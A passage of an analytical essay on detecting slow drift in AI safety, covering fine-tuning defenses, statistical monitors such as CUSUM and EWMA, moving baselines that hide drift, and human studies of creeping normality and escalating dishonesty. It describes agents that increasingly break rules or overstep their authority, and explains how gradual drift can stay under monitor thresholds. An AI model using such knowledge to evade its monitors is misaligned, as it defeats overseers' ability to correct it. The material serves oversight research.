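Replay did less well in the experiments by Guo, Wu and Yiu. Mixing 10% safety data into each subject's training data left the score at 50.9 after five subjects, versus 24.9 without it. Their method, SafeAnchor, kept the score at 81.6. SafeAnchor estimates which directions in weight space are sensitive, removes most of each update's movement in those directions, and estimates them again after every subject. When they skipped the repeated estimates, the score after three subjects was 80.1 instead of 85.2. This fits Springer and colleagues' warning that the sensitive directions shift as the model changes.

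SafeAnchor makes the losses smaller and therefore harder to notice. The score fell by about two points per subject, from 91.4 to 89.8, 87.1, 85.2, 83.4 and 81.6, while repeated runs differed by about one point. This is much closer to the slow change that the premise describes. SafeAnchor compares the model's refusal rate with the original model's and starts corrective training if the rate falls by more than 5%. If a developer applied the same rule to the overall score, it would trigger an alarm after the third subject, but only if each version were compared with the original model. No single subject lowered the score by more than about 3%, so comparing each version with the previous one would never trigger an alarm.

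Another defense leaves out the most damaging training examples. Bach and colleagues found that these tend to change the weights most, often because they demand a terse answer where the model would normally write a long one. After four tasks, filtering them out reduced Qwen3-4B's attack success rate from 16.6% to 6.0%. Filtering at random reduced it to 11.8%, so a good part of the benefit may come from training on less data.

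Evidence is mixed on whether safety can be restored after fine-tuning. Guo, Chen and colleagues brought the attack success rate back to zero with only 10 safety examples after the 100-example fine-tune, and with 50 after the 5,000-example one. The repaired models kept their general knowledge, but the main results don't show whether they began to refuse harmless requests, as Mistral did. When Shao and colleagues applied safety training after a self-training run, the share of safe responses rose only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the level before the run. A developer who has kept the earlier weights can return to them instead, but loses whatever the model has learned since.

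All of these defenses depend on measuring safety reliably, and the models used to measure it can change too. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) reports that harmless fine-tuning also weakens guard models, raising the attack success rate in its tests from 9.2% to 17.1%. A company that fine-tunes its guard model along with its main model could therefore see fewer alarms while both get worse.

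## How well statistical monitors catch a slow trend

Even a guard model that stays the same only labels transcripts, so someone still has to decide whether the number of violations is rising. Suppose an auditor reads 500 transcripts of an agent's work each month. The agent starts out breaking its rules in 2.0% of tasks, and the true rate then rises by 0.2 percentage points a month. On average, the auditor will find 10 violations in the first month, 11 in the second and 22 after a year.

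Chance moves these counts by more than that. At a rate of 2%, the standard error of one audit (the typical size of its chance error) is about 0.63 points, and the standard error of the difference between two audits is about 0.9. The monthly rise is about a quarter of that, so comparing each month with the one before will not reveal it. After a year, the rate is 2.4 points above its starting value, but the standard error of the difference has grown to 1.1 points because counts vary more at higher rates. The gap from the first audit is therefore only about two standard errors.

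That comparison leaves out the 11 audits in between. A straight line fitted through all 13 would typically have a slope about 3.4 standard errors above zero, which is much stronger evidence from the same transcripts. The comparison also relies on an imprecise baseline. If the first audit finds 14 violations instead of 10, the baseline is 2.8%, and every later gap will look 0.8 points too small. Reading 5,000 transcripts once, at approval, would reduce the baseline's standard error to 0.2 points.

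### Three monitors

Good monitors combine many readings in a similar way, but update the result each time a new one arrives. To compare them, it helps to measure everything in units of the normal variation, so that a single reading has a standard deviation of 1. If x is the latest reading, three common monitors work as follows:

- A *single-reading threshold* raises an alarm when x > baseline + 3.
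- *CUSUM*, short for cumulative sum, updates a running total, S = max(0, S + x − baseline − k), and raises an alarm when S > h.
- An *exponentially weighted moving average*, or EWMA, updates an average, Z = (1 − w) × Z + w × x, and raises an alarm when Z > baseline + L × √(w/(2 − w)).

The single-reading threshold, the factory rule from earlier sections, uses only the current reading. CUSUM keeps a running total, S, of how far readings exceed the baseline, after subtracting an allowance k from each. With k = 0.5 and readings of 1.2, 0.3 and 0.9 above the baseline, S goes from 0 to 0.7, 0.5 and 0.9. When nothing has changed, the allowance keeps pulling S back towards zero.

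The weight w in the EWMA determines how quickly old readings lose influence. At w = 0.05, averaging reduces the standard deviation from 1 to 0.16, which makes much smaller changes detectable, but the average lags behind a moving value.

The allowance, k, determines what size of change CUSUM detects best. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting k to half the step the operator wants to detect, so the common default of 0.5 suits a step of 1. That default works less well for a slow drift. If behavior moves by 0.01 a day, the average reading stays below the allowance for the first 50 days, so S rises little except by chance.

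Lowering a monitor's threshold makes it faster but also produces more false alarms, so a fair comparison must hold false alarms constant. They are usually measured by the *false-alarm interval*, the average time between alarms when nothing has changed. The *detection delay* is the time from the start of a change to the alarm. *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift* (Ross, Adams and colleagues, 2012) illustrates why the interval matters with a detector that reports five changes in 500 observations. All five may be false if the detector averages one false alarm every 100 observations, but they are probably real if it averages one every 5,000.

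For a step of known size, CUSUM has the shortest worst-case average delay of any monitor with the same average time between false alarms. *A Numerical Approach to Performance Analysis of Quickest Change-Point Detection Procedures* (Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky, 2009) reviews results in which the best-tuned EWMA takes 23% longer than CUSUM to detect a step in the average of normally distributed readings. Both results are for steps, so they don't show how well either monitor detects drift.

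### Measured delays under a steady drift

Statisticians have calculated how these monitors perform when the average rises in a straight line. *Compute ARLs of CUSUM control charts under drift* and *Compute ARLs of EWMA control charts under drift*, both by Knoth, reproduce figures that Zou, Liu and Wang published in 2009. The table shows the average number of readings before the alarm, with one reading a day. Every monitor in it has a false-alarm interval of about 1,730 days. The last column estimates how far behavior has moved when the CUSUM with k = 0.25 raises the alarm, by multiplying the slope by that monitor's delay.

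| Drift per day | CUSUM, k = 0.25 | CUSUM, k = 0.75 | EWMA, w = 0.035 | EWMA, w = 0.23 | Change by the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 345 | 470 | 317 | 440 | 0.17 |
| 0.001 | 231 | 317 | 215 | 297 | 0.23 |
| 0.01 | 57 | 69 | 56 | 66 | 0.57 |
| 0.1 | 15 | 14 | 16 | 14 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 4.6 |

A slower drift takes longer to catch, but behavior changes less before the alarm. A drift of 0.001 a day goes undetected for about four times as long as one of 0.01 a day, but has changed behavior less than half as much by then. This counts against the idea that a slow change necessarily gets further than a fast one before anyone can detect it.

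CUSUM is better at catching steps, but the EWMA with the small weight slightly outperforms it on slow drifts. Tuning matters more than the choice between the two types. A small allowance or weight works better for slow drifts, and a large one works better for fast drifts. By direct calculation, a single-reading threshold with the same false-alarm interval would take about 115 days to catch a drift of 0.01, twice as long as the best monitors in the table.

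Without noise, the CUSUM total with the default k = 0.5 would start to rise on day 50 and pass its threshold of 5.62 around day 84. The average delay in the published figures is only 62 days, because noise often produces a run of high readings that pushes the total over the threshold early.

An extremely slow drift may trigger an alarm only slightly sooner than no drift at all. In figures that Gan published in 1991 and Knoth reproduced, three EWMA monitors averaged one false alarm every 500 days. A drift of 0.0001 a day shortened the average wait for an alarm only to between 424 and 482 days. Most of those alarms would have happened anyway, and after the average wait, behavior would have moved by less than 0.05. An engineer who investigated an alarm would probably find nothing wrong and dismiss it.

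In that comparison, the EWMA also took longer to detect a slow drift when it put more weight on recent readings. At a drift of 0.001 a day, it needed 185 days with a weight of 0.047 and 289 days with a weight of 0.676, which makes it nearly a single-reading threshold.

### How long an ideal monitor needs

A simple formula shows why slowing a drift by some factor lengthens the detection delay by a smaller factor. An ideal monitor would be given the shape of the change but not its start time. For each reading, it would divide the likelihood of that reading with the change by its likelihood without the change. The logarithm of this ratio is the reading's evidence for a change, and the monitor would add up this evidence.

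If the readings are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a reading taken when the true deviation is x adds an average of x²/2 to the monitor's total evidence. This average is the KL divergence, which Dongre and colleagues also used to compare models. The monitor raises an alarm when the total reaches b = ln(false-alarm interval).

For a step of size d, the evidence after T days is T × d²/2. Setting this equal to b gives

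delay for a step = 2b/d².

For a drift of slope s, the deviation after t days is s × t. The evidence is the sum of s²t²/2 over all the days so far, which is approximately s²T³/6. Setting this equal to b gives

delay for a drift = (6b/s²)^(1/3).

With a false-alarm interval of 1,000 days, b is about 6.9. The ideal monitor then catches a step of 1 in about 14 days and a drift of 0.01 a day in about 75 days, by which time the deviation has reached about 0.75.

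These formulas agree with a general result in *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli, 2021). Liang and colleagues proved that, as the false-alarm interval grows, the shortest achievable delay approaches the time when the accumulated KL divergence reaches the logarithm of that interval. Their proof assumes independent readings and a precisely known baseline.

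The formula is also only a first approximation. For an interval of 1,730 days and a slope of 0.01, it gives 77 days, while the monitors in the table average as little as 56. At a slope of 0.0005, it gives 564 days, compared with 317 in the table. Part of the gap at this lower slope comes from false alarms, since about 18% of monitors would raise an alarm within 345 days even if there were no trend. The formula is therefore more useful for comparing changes than for predicting when a monitor will raise an alarm.

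If an auditor reads ten times as many transcripts, the square of the same change's size in standard deviations grows tenfold. This cuts the detection delay tenfold for a step, but only by a factor of about 2.2 for a drift.

An operator can make false alarms from a drift monitor much rarer with little added delay in detection. Raising the interval between false alarms from 1,000 days to 10,000 lengthens the detection delay from 75 days to 82 for the drift, and from 14 to 18 for the step.

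A self-reinforcing drift, which the refund habit might be, is caught sooner than a steady one. If the deviation grows by 0.01 on the first day and its daily growth increases by 1% each day, the accumulated evidence reaches b after about 63 days instead of 75. The deviation is then 0.88, somewhat higher than when the steady drift is caught.

### The harm done before the alarm

The ideal monitor also allows a fairer comparison of slow and sudden change. The earlier comparison looked at the agent's violations, so it depended on a particular threshold. Suppose instead that harm accumulates each day until the alarm, when someone stops it. The total harm depends on how each day's harm grows with the size of the deviation.

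If each extra violation does the same damage, daily harm is proportional to the deviation. Harm can also grow faster. For example, if an accident requires two drifting agents to overstep on the same task, the number of extra accidents grows roughly with the square of the deviation, or with the cube if it requires three.

The table compares a step of 1 with a drift of 0.01 a day. The ideal monitor has a false-alarm interval of 1,000 days. The CUSUM has k = 0.5 and a false-alarm interval of about 1,730 days. Its figures are numerical estimates that allow for alarms coming early or late.

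| Daily harm grows with | Step, ideal monitor | Drift, ideal monitor | Step, CUSUM | Drift, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the deviation | 14 | 28 | 12 | 22 |
| its square | 14 | 14 | 12 | 11 |
| its cube | 14 | 8 | 12 | 7 |

The drift does about twice as much harm as the step if harm is proportional to the deviation, about the same if harm grows with the square of the deviation, and about half as much if it grows with the cube. The CUSUM estimates follow the same pattern, so this result doesn't depend on the ideal monitor, even though the formula overestimates individual delays.

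The two totals are equal when harm grows with the square of the deviation, because evidence grows with the square too. The ideal monitor raises an alarm once the squared deviations add up to 2b, or about 14, whatever path the deviation takes. Ordinary harm grows more slowly than the square, so a small deviation produces very little evidence per unit of harm, and a slow drift can do a lot of harm before the alarm. When harm grows faster than the square, a slow drift does less harm before the alarm than an abrupt change does.

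If harm grows as the pth power of a drift's size, total harm is proportional to s^((p−2)/3), where s is the drift's speed. Making a drift ten times slower multiplies total harm by about 2.2 when p = 1 and divides it by about 2.2 when p = 3. Under these assumptions, a slower drift does more total harm only when p is less than 2.

The comparison with a step also depends on the size of the step. If harm is proportional to the deviation, a step of 0.5 does as much harm as the drift of 0.01, because the step takes 55 days to catch. Smaller steps do more harm than the drift. The formula fails for very large steps, because no monitor can raise an alarm before the first reading. With harm still proportional to the deviation, a step of 30 does more in one day than the drift does in 75.

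The violation rate of the agent that goes from 1% to 20% normally varies by about one percentage point. The overnight jump raises it by 19 points at once, while the slow rise adds 0.095 points a day. An ideal monitor with a fixed baseline would catch the slow rise after roughly 17 days and 130 extra violations. The single-reading threshold would catch it after 470, and the overnight jump causes 190 on its first day.

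So with good monitoring, the slow version of this change does less harm, even though each violation does the same damage. Its advantage is greater if harm becomes irreversible at a deviation of, say, 1, because the drift of 0.01 a day would typically trigger an alarm before reaching that point. But all of these figures depend on a fixed baseline and on someone acting on the alarm.

### When the baseline follows the drift

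A moving baseline changes the result completely. Suppose that the operator updates the baseline B each day by the rule

B = (1 − w) × B + w × x

and compares the next day's reading with it. This is the same average that the EWMA monitor uses, but it now serves as the standard of comparison.

Under a steady drift, the gap between behavior and baseline grows by s each day, and the update removes a fraction w of it. On average,

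gap tomorrow = (1 − w) × gap today + s.

The gap stops growing at s/w, when the baseline moves as much each day as the behavior does. With s = 0.01 and w = 0.05, it settles at 0.2. After 1,000 days the true change reaches 10, but the visible gap is still 0.2, a fifth of the normal variation. CUSUM doesn't solve the problem, because the gap is smaller than its allowance of 0.5, so its total keeps falling back towards zero.

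A smaller w makes more of the drift visible. At w = 0.01 the gap would settle at 1, though it would take most of a year to get there. The operator could also compare B with its approved starting value. B rises by 0.01 a day too, so a plot of it would show the full drift about three weeks late. This is the EWMA monitor again, and the operator needs only to keep the original value.

A moving baseline also adjusts to a step that isn't caught quickly. When w = 0.05, the gap between the new behavior and the baseline shrinks by 5% a day, so half of it is gone after 14 days. The ideal monitor needs about that long to catch a step of 1 against a fixed baseline. If nobody notices the step for a few months, the baseline will nearly match the new behavior.

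Liang and colleagues analyze a related case, in which the change gradually fades. Their guarantee of eventual detection holds if the evidence in each reading shrinks slowly enough, but fails if it shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of readings since the change. A gap that halves every two weeks shrinks much faster than that, so the evidence may never add up to enough to trigger an alarm.

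Some widely used detectors have moving baselines built in. Ross and colleagues use an EWMA to monitor the error rate of a *classifier*, a program that sorts items into categories. Since the normal error rate is usually unknown, they estimate it by averaging all the results so far. Under a steady drift, this average rises half as fast as the error rate, hiding half of the change. The gap between the two still grows, which is far better than a constant gap, but the alarm is delayed. They designed the method mainly for abrupt changes.

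Other detectors compare two stretches of recent data. If two adjacent windows each hold 50 daily readings and the readings drift by 0.001 a day, the drift makes the windows' averages differ by 0.05, while chance alone typically makes them differ by 0.2. Both windows move along with the drift, so the difference it causes stays at 0.05 however long it continues. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* warns that small windows, though good for sudden changes, may not capture gradual ones.

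Windows also have to be long enough to contain the evidence. Ordinary CUSUM needs only its latest total, but that isn't enough for the ideal monitor when the deviation grows over time. Liang and colleagues give an example with the readings 1, 0 and 10, where the average grows exponentially after the change. After two readings, the change most likely started on the second day. The third reading makes the first day more likely, so a monitor that had discarded the first reading would lack evidence it needs. Liang and colleagues therefore keep a window of past readings, which must be at least about as long as the expected delay. For a drift of 0.01 a day, that is at least roughly 75 days.

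### When nobody knows how fast the drift is

The ideal monitor uses the true slope of the drift, which real operators don't know in advance. A *likelihood-ratio monitor* estimates the slope from the data. For every possible starting day, it fits the straight-line drift that best explains the readings since then. It raises an alarm when the best of these fits explains the readings much better than no change would.

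With a standard deviation of 1, and x now standing for the amount by which a reading exceeds the baseline, the calculation for one possible starting day is:

- estimated slope = Σ(j × x) / Σj²
- evidence = (Σ(j × x))² / (2 × Σj²)

Here j is the number of days since that start, and the sums cover all readings after it. Later readings get more weight because a real drift would have moved them further. A monitor that checks only for increases excludes starting days with a negative estimated slope.

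Xu, Wang and Reynolds (2013), in *A Generalized Likelihood Ratio Control Chart for Monitoring the Process Mean*, developed a likelihood-ratio monitor for linear drift. According to *The Design of GLR Control Charts for Process Monitoring*, a dissertation on the same type of monitor, the operator only has to tune the alarm threshold. The alarm includes estimates of when the drift started and how fast it is. If the change is a linear drift, this version detects it sooner than a likelihood-ratio monitor designed for steps, across a wide range of slopes.

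The estimated start is especially useful with AI systems, because a slow change has no obvious starting date. If the estimate were early March, for example, engineers would know which updates and memory entries to examine first.

In the monthly audit, the drift is about 0.32 standard deviations a month. If the auditor has a precise baseline and accepts one false alarm every ten years, the expected evidence from a linear drift reaches the ideal monitor's threshold after about six months, when the rate is 3.2%. The underlying rate doesn't cross a single-reading threshold of three standard errors until the tenth month. A likelihood-ratio monitor would take somewhat longer than six months. It tries many slopes and could fit one to noise, so it needs a higher threshold than the ideal monitor.

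Another approach is to design the monitor for the change that is hardest to detect. Hou, Oleyaeimotlagh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Quickest Change Detection in Non-Stationary Processes*, assume that the operator can list the paths a change might take but doesn't know which one it will follow. If one path is the hardest to detect in a precise mathematical sense, then under certain conditions a monitor designed for it has the shortest worst-case detection delay across all the paths. The researchers tested the method on approaching aircraft and the spread of COVID-19, where the signal grows over time in a way nobody knows beforehand.

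For an AI agent, the hardest path to detect might be the slowest drift that the operator considers worth catching. Someone has to choose that rate of drift. A monitor tuned to a very slow drift will react more slowly to large changes than one designed for them, so it makes sense to also check each reading against a threshold.

### Tests on working AI systems

Most published tests on AI involve classifiers rather than agents. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (2024), Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues tested monitors for medical-imaging AI in work led by the US Food and Drug Administration. They simulated a clinic that processes 100 CT images a day. For the first month, 0–1% of the images showed the body from the wrong angle. After that, 3–5% did.

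CUSUM flagged the change two days after it began. The single-reading threshold, applied to each day's average, raised one alarm on day 37, but the following days looked normal, so an operator might have dismissed it. In a similar test with chest X-rays, the share of wrong images rose from 0–1% to 2–4%, and CUSUM flagged the change after one day. The single-reading threshold spotted individual wrong images well, but averaging over a day hid them among the many normal ones.

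These were small step changes in the images a model received, so they don't show how either monitor would handle drift in a model's own behavior. They do support the idea that adding up small deviations can catch a lasting change that daily averages barely reveal. In another test, which mixed children's X-rays with adults', CUSUM also gave several false alarms before the change, partly because older teenagers' X-rays look much like adults'.

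*Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* compared 15 methods on artificial data with abrupt and gradual changes, using window sizes of 50. A method based on a test for differences in proportions did best on abrupt changes. Among the monitors borrowed from quality control, an EWMA and a method that measures the distance between successive errors tied for best on gradual changes when paired with the stronger of two classifiers. As in the calculations for linear drift, the best monitor for abrupt changes was not the best for gradual ones.

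The test is less informative about delay because it measured each classifier's performance as it retrained after alarms, not how soon the alarms came. The gradual changes were also fairly quick, each lasting 1,000 samples in a stream of 40,000. Finally, the test depended on knowing the correct answer to every example, whereas an operator checking whether an agent exceeded its authority usually has to pay someone to read the transcript or trust another model's judgment.

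### Correlated readings, many measures and unmeasured behavior

The calculations above assume that each reading's chance error is independent of the others, which is often false for agents. For example, a difficult project may keep an agent busy for a week and raise its violation rate every day. If half of each day's chance error carries over to the next, the noise that matters for detecting slow changes has three times the variance. The ideal monitor then needs about 41 days instead of 14 to catch a step of 1, and 108 instead of 75 to catch a drift of 0.01.

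The larger problem is false alarms. A CUSUM set up for independent readings responds to a bad week as it would to a real change, and with errors this persistent, the time between false alarms would fall from almost five years to weeks. An operator can avoid this by estimating the persistence from past data and raising the threshold, but a higher threshold also delays the detection of real changes.

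Transcripts within a single audit can also be correlated, since overstepping depends heavily on the task, as Cao and colleagues found. If the auditor's 500 transcripts are 100 tasks done five times each, they contain little more information than 100 transcripts would, and the true standard error is about twice what the usual formula gives. Using a wider variety of tasks would help more than reading more transcripts of the same ones.

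Operators also tend to watch many measures. If they watch 50 independent measures, each with a false-alarm interval of 1,000 days, they will get a false alarm about every 20 days. To reduce this to one every 1,000 days, they must raise the interval for each measure to 50,000 days. In the ideal case, this increases the detection delay from 75 to 87 days for the drift and from 14 to 22 days for the step. Slow drift therefore gives operators little reason to watch fewer measures, provided that they adjust the thresholds.

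A monitor can't catch a trend in behavior that it doesn't measure, whatever its threshold. Ross and colleagues set aside changes that leave a classifier's error rate the same, because they consider them very rare and harmless to its performance. That is reasonable for a classifier that only has to be right, but much less so for an agent, which may break more rules while completing its tasks just as well.

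Even a measure that seems relevant can miss the change. Zamzmi and colleagues tried several ways of summarizing CT images for the monitor. One summary came from a network that had learned to compress images without being told which angle was correct. With this summary, the single-reading threshold flagged at most 1.4% of the images taken from the wrong angle, because they looked about as typical as the right ones. It also raised very few false alarms, so an operator who judged the monitor by how rarely it raised an alarm would have thought it was working well. With a summary from a network trained to tell the angles apart, the same threshold caught about 98% of the wrong-angle images.

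## Whether people notice gradual change

When no monitor measures the behavior that is changing, the people who work with the system may be the only ones who can notice the change. According to a popular story, they won't notice if it is slow. In the story, a frog dropped into boiling water jumps out, but a frog in cool water stays put and cooks as the water slowly heats up. Writers have used the story to warn about the Cold War, the loss of civil liberties, abusive relationships and climate change.

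### The frog

Physiologists heated frogs in the nineteenth century, with conflicting results. In 1869, Friedrich Goltz warmed water from 17.5°C to 56°C in about ten minutes while looking for the location of the soul. A frog without a brain stayed in the water, but an intact one tried to escape at 25°C. In 1872, Heinzmann heated water from about 21°C to 37.5°C over 90 minutes and reported that a normal frog did not try to leave. Carl Fratscher heated the water even more slowly in 1875, and two frogs stayed in it for over two hours until they stopped breathing. When he turned up the flame under another frog, it became agitated and tried to get out. William Sedgwick concluded in 1888 that the different heating rates explained the conflicting results.

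Modern biologists reject the story. Victor Hutchison, a zoologist who studied how amphibians respond to heat, said that frogs warmed by about 1°C a minute become more and more active and jump out if they can. The other half of the story is also wrong, since a frog dropped into boiling water dies instead of jumping out. More recently, researchers in São Paulo heated bullfrogs in a dry container at various speeds. However fast the temperature rose, all 15 normally hydrated frogs left, at an average body temperature of 35.9°C. Of 15 severely dehydrated frogs, eight stayed and died. Even the slowest heating was a little faster than Fratscher's, so the experiment doesn't quite settle what happened in 1875.

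The healthy bullfrogs responded to the temperature itself and not to how quickly it had changed, as a monitor with a fixed baseline would. People can respond the same way to anything that hurts at a certain level. But a reviewer feels no pain when an agent's violation rate passes 5%, and has to compare the agent's work with a record or a memory. The frogs' behavior doesn't show how well people make that comparison. Results of this kind don't even carry over from one lizard species to another, because the speed of heating affects some and not others.

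### Creeping normality

*Creeping normality* is people's tendency to accept a large change as normal when it comes in small steps, although they would have objected to the same change all at once. The scientist Jared Diamond used the idea to explain why the people of Easter Island would cut down their last tree. He suspected that the forest had disappeared over decades, too slowly to cause alarm. His explanation is a guess about what people noticed centuries ago, so it illustrates the idea but doesn't test it.

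The fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly described a related problem as *shifting baselines*, in which each generation of scientists treats the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal. The baseline moves because the people who remember the earlier state retire, even if nobody misjudges or forgets anything. The same could happen much faster in a team that looks after an AI system, if its members change jobs every few years.

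Experiments on vision provide more direct evidence. Gino and Bazerman cite work by Simons (2000) showing that people often fail to notice gradual changes right in front of their eyes. But unlike someone watching a picture change, a reviewer of an AI system can compare its earlier and current outputs side by side, if anyone has kept the earlier ones.

The idea of creeping normality combines two claims that need separate evidence. One is that people don't notice gradual change, and the other is that they notice it but mind it less than abrupt change. Better records would help people notice a change but might do little to make them mind it more.

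### Pennies in a jar

*When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) reports the experiment that researchers most often cite as evidence that people miss gradual change. A later replication failed, but the design is worth examining because it is almost the test needed to evaluate the argument that slow change is more dangerous. One group of reviewers sees a change in steps, another sees it all at once, and both end up judging the same thing.

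In the first study, 76 people looked at photographs of a jar of pennies. Each photograph came with an estimate of how much money the jar held, which they had to accept or reject. To accept it, they signed a statement that they honestly believed the estimate was accurate to within 10%. The jar always held about $10. One group saw estimates of about $10 for ten rounds, then a jump to $14. The other group saw estimates that rose by about 40 cents a round and reached $14 in the same round. From then on, both groups saw identical estimates.

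The reviewers had a conflict of interest, like an auditor paid by a client. They earned 4% of every estimate they accepted, but the computer checked one decision in ten and charged them $5 if they had accepted an estimate that was too far off. Accepting a $14 estimate that was too far off therefore earned them 56 cents and cost them an average of 50 cents in penalties, so they had little financial reason to choose either way.

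The table shows the share of each group that accepted the $14 estimates.

| Round | Gradual rise | Sudden jump |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 26% | 3% |
| 12 | 61% | 24% |
| 13 | 53% | 29% |
| 14 | 61% | 32% |
| 15 | 50% | 21% |
| 16 | 61% | 37% |

Over the six rounds, the gradual group accepted 52% of the estimates, while the group that saw a sudden jump accepted 24%. The second group also became more accepting, from 3% in the first round after the jump to 37% in the last. Gino and Bazerman suggest that these participants may have adapted to the inflated estimates or begun to doubt their own judgment. If so, a sudden change that nobody reverses can also come to seem normal, much as a moving baseline eventually adjusts to a step change.

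The explanation doesn't account for the gradual group's low acceptance in round 11, which was only 26%, compared with 61% in round 12. The step into round 11 was about the same size as the ones before it. Perhaps the jar looked emptier in the round 11 photograph, since acceptance also rose sharply between those two rounds in the other group.

The second study, with 74 people, tested whether the reviewers believed the estimates they had signed. After 12 rounds of accepting and rejecting estimates, they made their own for the next four jars. The gradual group guessed $11.14 on average and the other group $10.23. If the slow rise had kept people from noticing the inflation, the gradual group would have guessed about $14. Their average was only about a quarter of the way from the other group's to $14, though 59% of them had accepted a $14 estimate in round 12. Even this shift may have been partly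 deliberate, because the study paid them more for a higher guess as long as it was within 10% of the truth.

Gino and Bazerman concluded from their four studies that people accept gradual misconduct more readily, partly because they fail to notice it. In the third study, the researchers had people complete word fragments, expecting those who had seen the gradual rise to produce fewer words about unethical behavior. This is an indirect measure of what people noticed. The guesses in the second study are more informative and suggest that many people signed for estimates they didn't believe.

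### The finding fails to replicate

Bazerman later took part in a direct replication of one representative study from the 2009 paper, and it did not confirm the original result. Bazerman no longer stands by the paper's claims and, in a note dated February 25, 2025, wrote of having "lost faith" in them.

The note appears on Many Co-Authors, a site where researchers who published with Francesca Gino report on the data behind their joint papers. The site followed allegations of data fraud in other papers by Gino, who denies them. According to Bazerman's entry, Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies, and Bazerman never had the raw data and doesn't have the data needed to reproduce the published results. Bazerman therefore can't recheck the original result and has to rely on new experiments, though this doesn't show that anything was wrong with the data.

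A failed replication can mean that an effect doesn't exist, or that it is much smaller than the first study suggested. Bazerman doesn't say in his note which is more likely here. Either way, the difference between 52% and 24% is no longer a reasonable estimate of how much more people will accept when a change is slow, or a sound basis for predicting how engineers will judge an AI system.

### Sliding into one's own misconduct

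The jar studies tested how people judge someone else. Researchers have also studied whether people slide into misconduct themselves, and those findings have held up somewhat better. *How Does Less Unethical Behavior Happen?* defines the *moral slippery slope effect* as the tendency of someone who has behaved unethically to repeat and escalate the behavior. This matters for AI systems because each change people approve could make the next one easier to approve.

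*The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (Köbis, van Prooijen and colleagues, 2017) found the opposite of a slippery slope. In the first study, 86 students each played the head of a construction company bidding against a rival for contracts. The higher bidder won unless someone bribed the official awarding the contract. Some players could invite the official on a private vacation, which guaranteed them an advantage in every later round. Others could first offer a banquet, which gave them an advantage in a quarter of the later rounds, and then add the vacation to gain an advantage in the rest. Both routes cost the same in total, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *When a “Golden Opportunity” to Bribe Arises, It’s Hard to Pass Up*.

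Jacobs reports in *We Don't Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior—We Jump Head First* that the odds of a player giving the severe bribe were 4.82 times higher when the game offered it at once than when players reached it gradually. If 20% of players had given the severe bribe by the gradual route, for example, that odds ratio would mean about 55% gave it when it was offered at once. Three more studies had results in the same direction, including one with real money at stake and one in which people played every role.

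Köbis and colleagues suggest that one serious act is easier to justify than two, because each new act threatens a person's self-image as a good person. Arithmetic may also explain part of the gap. Suppose people accept any offer half the time, whatever they have done before. Half will then give the severe bribe if it is the only offer, but only a quarter will give it if the banquet comes first, because they can refuse at either stage. The odds are 1 to 1 in the first case and 1 to 3 in the second, which gives an odds ratio of 3 without any effect on conscience.

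The same arithmetic applies when a company requires someone to approve every version of an AI system, since each version is another chance to say no. Much of the drift described in earlier sections happens without anyone having to approve it. For example, an agent can gradually fill its memory with successful refunds without approval for each entry, and its operators can let the change continue by doing nothing. Gino and Bazerman cite research on *omission bias*, people's tendency to judge harm more leniently when it comes from failing to act. If that bias applies here, operators of AI systems may be less resistant to gradual change than participants in the bribery experiments were.

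### From occasional to constant cheating

More recent work supports the idea of a slippery slope, at least for small, repeated acts. In *Dishonest behavior can transition to continuous ethical transgressions* (Reeck and Ariely, 2025), participants briefly saw a pattern of dots and had to say which side of a line had more. Choosing one side paid 5 cents and choosing the other paid half a cent, whether or not the answer was right, so people could earn more by lying.

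Reeck and Ariely looked for people who eventually stopped giving honest answers. They counted someone as a continuous cheater if the person chose the better-paid side on every trial from some point until the end, and if that stretch covered at least the last tenth of the trials where honesty cost money. In the first experiment, 19 of 36 students met this definition, and in the second, 15 of 78 did. Some switched as early as the first trial, and others after more than 80 trials. People answered faster after switching, which suggests that they had stopped considering each case.

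To compare gradual and sudden change, Reeck and Ariely reanalyzed data from *The Slippery Slope* (2015), by Welsh and colleagues. In one of its studies, 92 people did 50 rounds of the dots task. For half, opportunities to cheat became steadily more common, while the other half got theirs all at once in the last five rounds. Twelve people (26.1%) in the gradual group cheated continuously, compared with three (6.5%) in the abrupt group. A larger study of 207 people showed the same pattern.

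The gradual group also had more opportunities to cheat before the final rounds. They may have cheated more because they had practiced more, in which case a sudden start followed by just as many opportunities might have had the same effect. A better comparison would give both groups the same number of opportunities and vary only how quickly the temptation grew.

Reeck and Ariely explain the difference in cheating by *moral disengagement*, the process by which people talk themselves out of guilt. Shortly before the end, participants had rated how much they agreed with excuses, such as that choosing the wrong side now and then is no big deal. The gradual group agreed more, and this statistically accounted for part of the difference. But everyone who became a continuous cheater had started before answering those questions, so the excuses may have followed the cheating instead of causing it.

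These results conflict less with the bribery experiments than they seem to. Köbis and colleagues counted how many people committed one serious act, while Reeck and Ariely counted how many turned a trivial act into a habit. A lie in the dots task never earned more than 4.5 cents and never became more serious. An operator who allows small violations every day is more like a participant in the dots task. Giving an agent full access to a payment system is more like the vacation bribe, and people may be more willing to do it all at once than in steps.

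In both sets of experiments, people generally knew what they were doing. Players in the bribery game rated severe bribery as less moral than mild bribery or none. In a third dots experiment, the continuous cheaters rated their own behavior as less accurate and less ethical than other participants rated theirs, and they estimated each side's true share of the dots about as accurately as everyone else. They had drifted into cheating while still knowing the right answer, so a warning that only tells people what they already know may not change their behavior much.

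### What people see between rounds

In that third experiment, about half of the 79 participants saw how much money they had earned so far between trials, while the others saw how many times they had chosen each side. Eighteen people (45.0%) in the first group cheated continuously, compared with four (10.3%) in the second. Participants could have worked out the tally themselves, but displaying it kept the total visible when each new choice was too small to matter.

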